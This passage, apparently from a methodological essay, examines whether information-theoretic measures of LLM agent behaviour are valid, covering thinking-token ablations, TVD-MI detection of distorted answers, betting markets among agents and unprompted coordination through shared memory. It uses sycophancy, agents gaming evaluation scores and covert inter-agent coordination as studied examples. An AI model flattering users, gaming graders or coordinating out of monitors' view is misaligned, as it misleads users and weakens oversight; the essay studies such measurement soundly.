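The strongest evidence from Qian and colleagues comes from an experiment in which they set the probability of a number of thinking tokens to zero, so that the models could not write them, and tested the models on three sets of math problems. Accuracy fell substantially, but it hardly changed when they banned the same number of randomly chosen other tokens. The decline was uneven, which Qian and colleagues attribute partly to the models using substitutes, such as "But wait" when they couldn't begin with "Wait".

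This is causal evidence that the words matter, and it does not depend on the MI label. Banning the same words would have had the same effect if the experimenters had taken the list from a linguist or guessed it after reading a few transcripts. The result also doesn't show that the hidden states before these words contain more information about the answer than other hidden states do, because banning "Wait" may simply prevent the model from checking its work.

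The control could also be stricter. A language model's vocabulary has well over 100,000 tokens, most of which rarely occur in a math solution. If Qian and colleagues drew the control tokens from the whole vocabulary, the model would rarely have used them anyway. Banning equally common tokens that never appeared at a peak would better test whether the peaks identify something special.

Qian and colleagues also used the words to improve the models. In one method, the model processes its hidden state a second time in the same layer whenever it produces a thinking token. This raised the Llama-8B reasoning model's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, by a relative 20%, which can't be more than a few problems. In the other method, if the model stops before using up its token budget, a thinking token prompts it to continue reasoning. On grade-school problems, accuracy then kept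 rising beyond 1,024 tokens, where the ordinary model had leveled off. Both methods rely on the list of words and don't compute HSIC while the model runs, since that would require the reference solution. Their success is therefore evidence for the list rather than for HSIC.

### Other quantities under the name of information

HSIC is one of several substitutes. Another is the MI between discrete codes that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues estimated. Compressing activations into codes can't add information, so the MI between the codes is a lower bound on the MI of the activations. The size of the gap depends on the compression method.

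Ton, Taufiq and Liu, in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, measure the "information gain" of each reasoning step in order to find the steps that fail. A common way to estimate such a gain is to ask how much a step helps a reference model predict the correct answer. Let L_j be the reference model's average loss on the answer, in bits, after it has read the question and the first j steps. The gain from step j is then

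L_j₋₁ − L_j = I(y; step j | question, earlier steps) + D_j₋₁ − D_j

where D_j is how much worse the reference model's predictions are than the best possible ones after j steps. If the reference model is perfect, both D terms are zero and the gain is a conditional MI. A real model's gain can be larger or smaller than the MI, or even negative.

For questions with one correct answer, a reasoning step can reduce a reference model's loss even though the conditional MI between the step and the answer, given the question, is zero. The MI is zero because the question already determines the answer. Suppose a model has to calculate 17 × 24, and the reference model gives the correct answer, 408, a probability of 1/8. With the step "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68" in its context, the probability rises to 1/2. The loss falls from 3 bits to 1, and the whole 2-bit gain comes from the improvement in the reference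 model's predictions.

The gain is therefore a kind of usable information, and it is more relevant than MI for judging reasoning. It measures how much easier a step makes the problem for a particular reference model. But a stronger reference model that could multiply these numbers immediately would gain nothing from the same step. A step that just states the correct answer would get the highest possible gain, even if the model that wrote it had guessed the answer.

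Other measures don't involve the correct answer. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses an entropy-based measure of each step to describe the "information flow" of a model's reasoning. On seven benchmarks, good reasoning had smooth transitions between steps but an uneven flow overall, and these patterns predicted its quality better than other internal signals did. The measure is therefore useful for prediction, but the entropy of a model's next word can be high either because the result of a calculation is uncertain or because "so", "thus" and "hence" would fit equally well. This entropy doesn't measure the dependence between two variables, so it differs from both transfer entropy and the causal "information flow" of Ay and Polani.

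## Tests of whether a measure deserves its name

The kinds of validity evidence that psychologists collect suggest six tests for a measure of agent behavior. Each test rules out different explanations of the measured value, so a measure can pass some and fail others.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate agents whose true information is known | The estimator works for data of this kind and size | Estimation error or a wrong formula |
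| Remove the construct and keep everything else | The value depends on the construct | Something else in the setup produces the value |
| Intervene on the supposed cause | The cause changes the behavior | A common cause, or influence in the other direction |
| Compare with an unlike measure | Both respond to the same property | One of them misses it, or the name covers several properties |
| Compare with simple rivals, such as the base rate, task difficulty or output length | The value adds something to the rivals | The value is a roundabout measure of a rival |
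| Predict a new outcome | The interpretation holds beyond the original data | A fault in the measure, the theory or the experiment |

### The tests applied to the sycophancy example

Suppose an agent endorses the wrong answer in 40 of 100 trials where the user states a wrong opinion and in 10 of 100 where the user does not. The mutual information between whether the user states a wrong opinion and whether the agent endorses the wrong answer is 0.091 bits, and a researcher wants to present this as a measure of sycophancy.

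To test the estimator, the researcher can simulate one agent with true rates of 40% and 10% and another with 25% in both conditions. With 200 trials, the plug-in estimate is only about 0.004 bits too high on average, which is small enough to distinguish the two agents easily. The simulation should include the grader's random errors, which lower the true value. It should also include agents that lack the construct but produce the same dependence in another way, such as the earlier agent that ignored its users and struggled with hard questions. MI passes this test only as a measure of dependence, not of influence.

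The control prompt could mention the same wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. If the agent still endorses it 38% of the time, MI remains 0.08 bits, and the agent is probably repeating whatever answer it has just read. If the rate falls to about 10%, the effect depends on the user's endorsement. A permutation null cannot replace this control because shuffling removes every kind of dependence at once. Scrambling the messages between agents was the same type of control, and it showed that speaker consistency does not require communication.

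The intervention is to decide by coin flip whether the user states an opinion on each question. If the rates stay at 40% and 10%, the opinions cause the difference. If both rates move to 25%, the difference came from the difficulty of the questions.

A measure chosen to be unlike the original should use different data. For example, the researcher could wait until the agent has answered correctly, have the user object without giving a reason, and count how often the agent backs down. The uncertainty coefficient from the original table would not qualify, because it uses the same data. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) reports how shared data can inflate agreement. Among its six measures of reasoning, those that relied on the models' final answers correlated fairly strongly with one another, while those derived from the reasoning text formed a separate layer.

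The comparison with simple rivals requires many agents. As the earlier pairs of rates showed, MI can be higher for agents that are rarely wrong, even when the cue adds equally many wrong answers, so it partly reflects their error rates. Output length is another rival, because a longer answer contains more passages that the grader could mistake for an endorsement. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) treats a high correlation between supposedly distinct constructs as a sign of contamination, and tests whether the suspect measure adds anything to the existing ones. The researcher could likewise test whether MI helps predict which agents give in to users once their error rates are known. A rival as strong as model size is for benchmark scores may need to be included in the statistical model. Kearns included model size, and the resulting estimates of ability predicted scores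 on unseen benchmarks better than an alternative based on scaling laws.

Finally, agents with high MI should give in more often in a new setting, for example when users ask for feedback on a flawed business plan. A measure can pass an agreement test and still fail this one. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), models' scores on questionnaires about sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, roughly as theory predicts, but their questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with their behavior in related tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its recommendation letters for women emphasized qualities such as warmth and generosity. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly compared questionnaire scores with ratings of 2,500 responses. It did not let a model judge responses from its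 own provider's models, a sensible precaution whenever the new outcome depends on a grader.

### What a difference in rates shows

With 100 trials per condition, the behavior rates differ by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 18 to 41. The interval comes from Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates. Unlike the value of 0.091 bits, the difference and its interval show that wrong opinions made wrong answers more common, by roughly how much, and how uncertain the estimate is.

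With ten trials per condition and the same proportions, the estimated MI is still 0.091 bits, but the interval for the difference runs from −8 to 60 points, which includes zero and a small effect in the opposite direction. An interval for MI could not show that the effect might be in the opposite direction, because MI is never negative.

### Betting, where a bit has a definite meaning

A bit has a concrete meaning in gambling. Suppose a gambler bets on fair coin flips at even odds, so a winning stake doubles. If they always know the result in advance, they have one bit of information per flip and can double their wealth every round by staking everything.

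If the gambler instead gets a tip that is right 90% of the time, staking everything would lead to ruin at the first wrong tip. In 1956, Kelly worked out the best strategy for long-run growth, which is to divide the money in proportion to one's beliefs. The gambler puts 90% on the side that the tip favors and 10% on the other. Wealth is multiplied by 1.8 after a correct tip and by 0.2 after a wrong one, for an average of

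0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 doublings per round

This equals the mutual information between the tip and the coin. As long as the gambler reinvests everything and cares about long-run growth, the amount of information gives its value without any interpretation.

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether this also holds for copies of Claude Opus 4.8 that bet against each other. The hidden state of the world consisted of three random bits, and each agent received a signal about it and stated a probability for each of the eight possible states. In the market, winners share the pool of all bets in proportion to their stakes. The odds are then the same for everyone and cancel when one compares two agents, which leaves

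growth of a − growth of b = information of a − information of b

Information here means how far an agent's stated probabilities move from the initial ones, on average. It equals mutual information if the stated probabilities are correct. Before the experiment, Qian published a criterion that no pair of agents should deviate from the equation by more than 0.05 nats. The largest deviation was 0.046 nats.

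This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Qian calculated both sides of the equation from the same stated probabilities, so the two sides must agree if those probabilities are correct, as Qian acknowledges. The test therefore checks whether the agents' probabilities were accurate. It was also easy to pass, because all agents within each of the four signal arrangements had equally informative signals, so the correct difference was zero for every pair. Eleven of the twelve agents claimed the right amount of information to four decimal places. The other claimed 1.301 nats instead of 1.386, a shortfall of 85 millinats. The largest deviation, 46 millinats, came from that agent's group. It is more than half of the shortfall and nearly three-quarters of the entire MI in the sycophancy example, which is 63 millinats.

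The experiment is more convincing as a test against known values. Qian knew how much each signal revealed, and the agents' reports nearly always matched. In another test, one signal was a coin flip and the other was the exclusive-or of that flip and the hidden bit. Agents given only one of these signals correctly reported that they had no information about the hidden bit. An agent given both scored 0.621 of the possible 0.693 nats. But an agent given three noisy signals together scored only 0.638 of 1.104 nats, so the measure depends on how well the model uses its signals as well as on what they contain.

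Qian also ran a live market in which the signals did differ. Three agents saw the same bit through sensors that were wrong 0%, 10% or 25% of the time, and bet their own wealth for 40 rounds. The agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs, and the full order matched the order of information in four. In the fifth, both of the others had lost everything. Ranking the agents by sensor accuracy would give the same order, so this result supports the link between knowledge and wealth more than it supports measuring knowledge in nats. In a further check, two agents with identical signals should have ended equally rich, but they did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. Qian attributes this to the agents' all-in bets, which meant that one deviating bet could ruin an agent for good. A Kelly bettor avoids this by keeping some money on every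 state it considers possible.

Qian's second prediction concerned how far a population of agents strays from a target. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. The target position paid a bonus γ, while an incentive of strength g paid more the closer an agent was to another position, with a maximum of 12g. The theory predicted that

average distance from the target ∝ V × g / γ

where V is the variance of the agents' positions. The prediction failed because its precondition never held. The theory requires the agents to stay spread out, with a V of at least 5.31, but the highest V in 72 runs was 4.85. The agents all gathered on the target if γ was greater than 12g, and usually near the other position if it was smaller. Close to the boundary, the outcome varied between runs with the same settings. Qian describes the law as "retired, not falsified", and by the published rules the experiment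 as a whole ended without a verdict.

Qian calls the distance from the target "misalignment" and V "goal dispersion". These names may not fit, because agents that all want the highest payment will move together when the payments change, even though their goals stay the same.

### Detecting manipulated answers

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, used a form of mutual information (MI) to detect manipulated answers when the correct answer is unknown. About 30 agents translated, summarized or reviewed the same text. Some had instructions to be faithful, and others to distort the content or make little effort. A language model read pairs of responses and judged whether both came from the same source text. The score is the rate of "same source" judgments for pairs from the same text minus the rate for pairs from different texts.

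This difference in rates is a lower bound on *total-variation mutual information* (TVD-MI), as *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains. The formula is

½ Σ |p(x,y) − p(x)p(y)|

In the sycophancy example, TVD-MI is 0.15, half the difference between the behavior rates. Like Shannon's MI, it is zero exactly when the variables are independent, and processing either variable cannot increase it. But it is not measured in bits and cannot exceed 1. Robertson and Koyejo chose it partly because the limit McAllester and Stratos proved on certifying large values is much less restrictive for a bounded measure.

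The researchers report results as an *AUC*, the probability that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair with one problematic response. Guessing gives 0.5. TVD-MI scored 0.70 to 0.77 on nine sets of translations and summaries, but only 0.54 on peer reviews. A language model that judged quality directly averaged 0.66 across all ten sets. It beat TVD-MI on one set, but only with access to the source and an average over many comparisons. When the researchers altered the surface of the summaries in one set, for example by inserting repeated patterns, TVD-MI stayed between 0.71 and 0.76. The language model scored 0.54 to 0.67 with the source and 0.46 to 0.51 without it.

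In a smaller experiment with another model as critic, plain embedding similarity separated good from problematic translations about as well as TVD-MI, but TVD-MI was clearly better on medical summaries. The judge with access to the source outperformed both measures on each set.

TVD-MI also measures what responses have in common, which may not be true. Peer reviews with manipulated results scored 0.893 and low-effort reviews scored 0.894, almost the same as faithful reviews (0.901). Reviews written by humans scored only 0.818, perhaps because the reviews they were compared with all came from one language model.

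*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares such scores on seven other collections of reviews, summaries and answers. It checks how well each score agrees with human ratings, whether it falls when content is removed or corrupted, and whether it rises when a text is changed without adding information. One of the scores, GEM, estimates Shannon mutual information from a language model's token probabilities.

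| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations rewarded (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI, whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| TVD-MI, individual statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Four language-model judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |

A researcher who relied on agreement alone would have chosen the judges, which agreed best with people but were easy to manipulate. TVD-MI on whole texts never rewarded manipulation, but the same would be true of a score that never changes. In two of the three collections of reviews, its score did not fall significantly even when the researchers reversed the reviewer's verdict. The version for individual statements, which Xu and colleagues introduced, detected most degradations, so insensitivity cannot explain its record against manipulation.

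Xu and colleagues also explain that the mathematical guarantee only partly protects these scores, because processing cannot raise the true value but can raise an estimate by up to twice the estimation error. In Robertson and Koyejo's experiment, changing the case of every fifth letter raised the TVD-MI score by 0.07, even though the change could not have added information about the source.

### Counting reads from a shared memory

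A plain count can also measure coordination. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to store notes. Two of the agents needed each other's intermediate results. Each agent's prompt described the store as that agent's own and never mentioned other agents. A run counted as coordination if any agent read a note whose current value another agent had written. By this count, GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none.

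The count is too high when agents happen to choose the same names for their notes. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and first ran it with new task wording. GPT-5 nano then appeared to coordinate in 17 of 50 runs, although its agents never looked at the list of notes. In 61 of the 76 reads, an agent looked up a name it had used itself, often "calc" or "temp", and got another agent's value, which had overwritten its own. The two agents that needed each other's results did not both answer correctly in any of the runs. Counting only reads of names the reader had not written itself reduces the 17 runs to 2. The stricter count changed nothing in the original experiment.

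A preregistered extension removed the construct by giving each agent a private store that no other agent could read, while keeping the prompts and commands the same. With the shared store, both of GPT-6 Astra's interdependent agents had answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in the second implementation. With private stores, they never both answered correctly. The difference in the first implementation is 98 percentage points, with an interval of 87 to 100, which is strong evidence that the notes influenced the answers. But the agents wrote notes in all 50 runs whether or not other agents could read them, so the writing is no evidence that they intended to communicate.

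The researchers also removed the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting". GPT-6 Astra's coordination fell from 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50 in both implementations, mostly because agents no longer looked for notes that arrived after their first check. The effect measured as MI is 0.93 bits out of a possible 1, but MI doesn't indicate whether the instruction made coordination more or less common.

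Even a simple rate depends on which runs are excluded. GPT-5.4 mini coordinated in 26 of 49 runs in the original and 7 of 28 in the replication with the same prompts. In the replication, the model often sent several commands in one reply. The software rejected these replies, which excluded 22 runs. The problem recurred in the extension, where about half of the rejected replies in the comparable condition began with a command to write a note, so excluding those runs removed agents that were about to leave something for others to read.

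### Screening without a settled construct

Some researchers argue that a measure can be useful before anyone has settled what it measures. Abrahamsson and colleagues think monitors can use reads of other agents' notes as a signal, provided they exclude the collisions. Robertson and Koyejo recommend using TVD-MI as a signal alongside other judgment, not as a ranking by itself.

A screen still needs evidence that it predicts the outcome in the setting where it will be used. Suppose a score flags 70% of manipulated answers and 30% of honest ones, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.77 if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread. If 2% of answers are manipulated, only about one in 22 flagged answers will be manipulated. That may be good enough for deciding which answers to check first, but not for penalizing an agent.

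A screen that isn't tied to a construct is also hard to trust when conditions change, because nobody knows why it worked. Robertson and Koyejo did not test agents that add as much detail from the source as possible just to match other responses. They expect such agents could raise their scores without giving better answers.

On the stricter view, researchers should report an unvalidated measure only as statistical dependence. Researchers need a name for what they are looking for during the many studies that validation takes, but they can state it as a hypothesis, and they lose little by describing the measure itself plainly. People also tend to keep using a name after they drop the cautions that came with it. Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves.

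The stricter view is the better rule for published claims, and researchers can still use the same number as a screen. The rule also allows causal claims that have the right evidence. If a coin flip decided when users stated wrong opinions, a researcher can say that those opinions raised the rate of wrong answers by 30 percentage points. To call the agent sycophantic, the researcher would also need at least the control with the unattributed answer and a successful prediction in a new setting.
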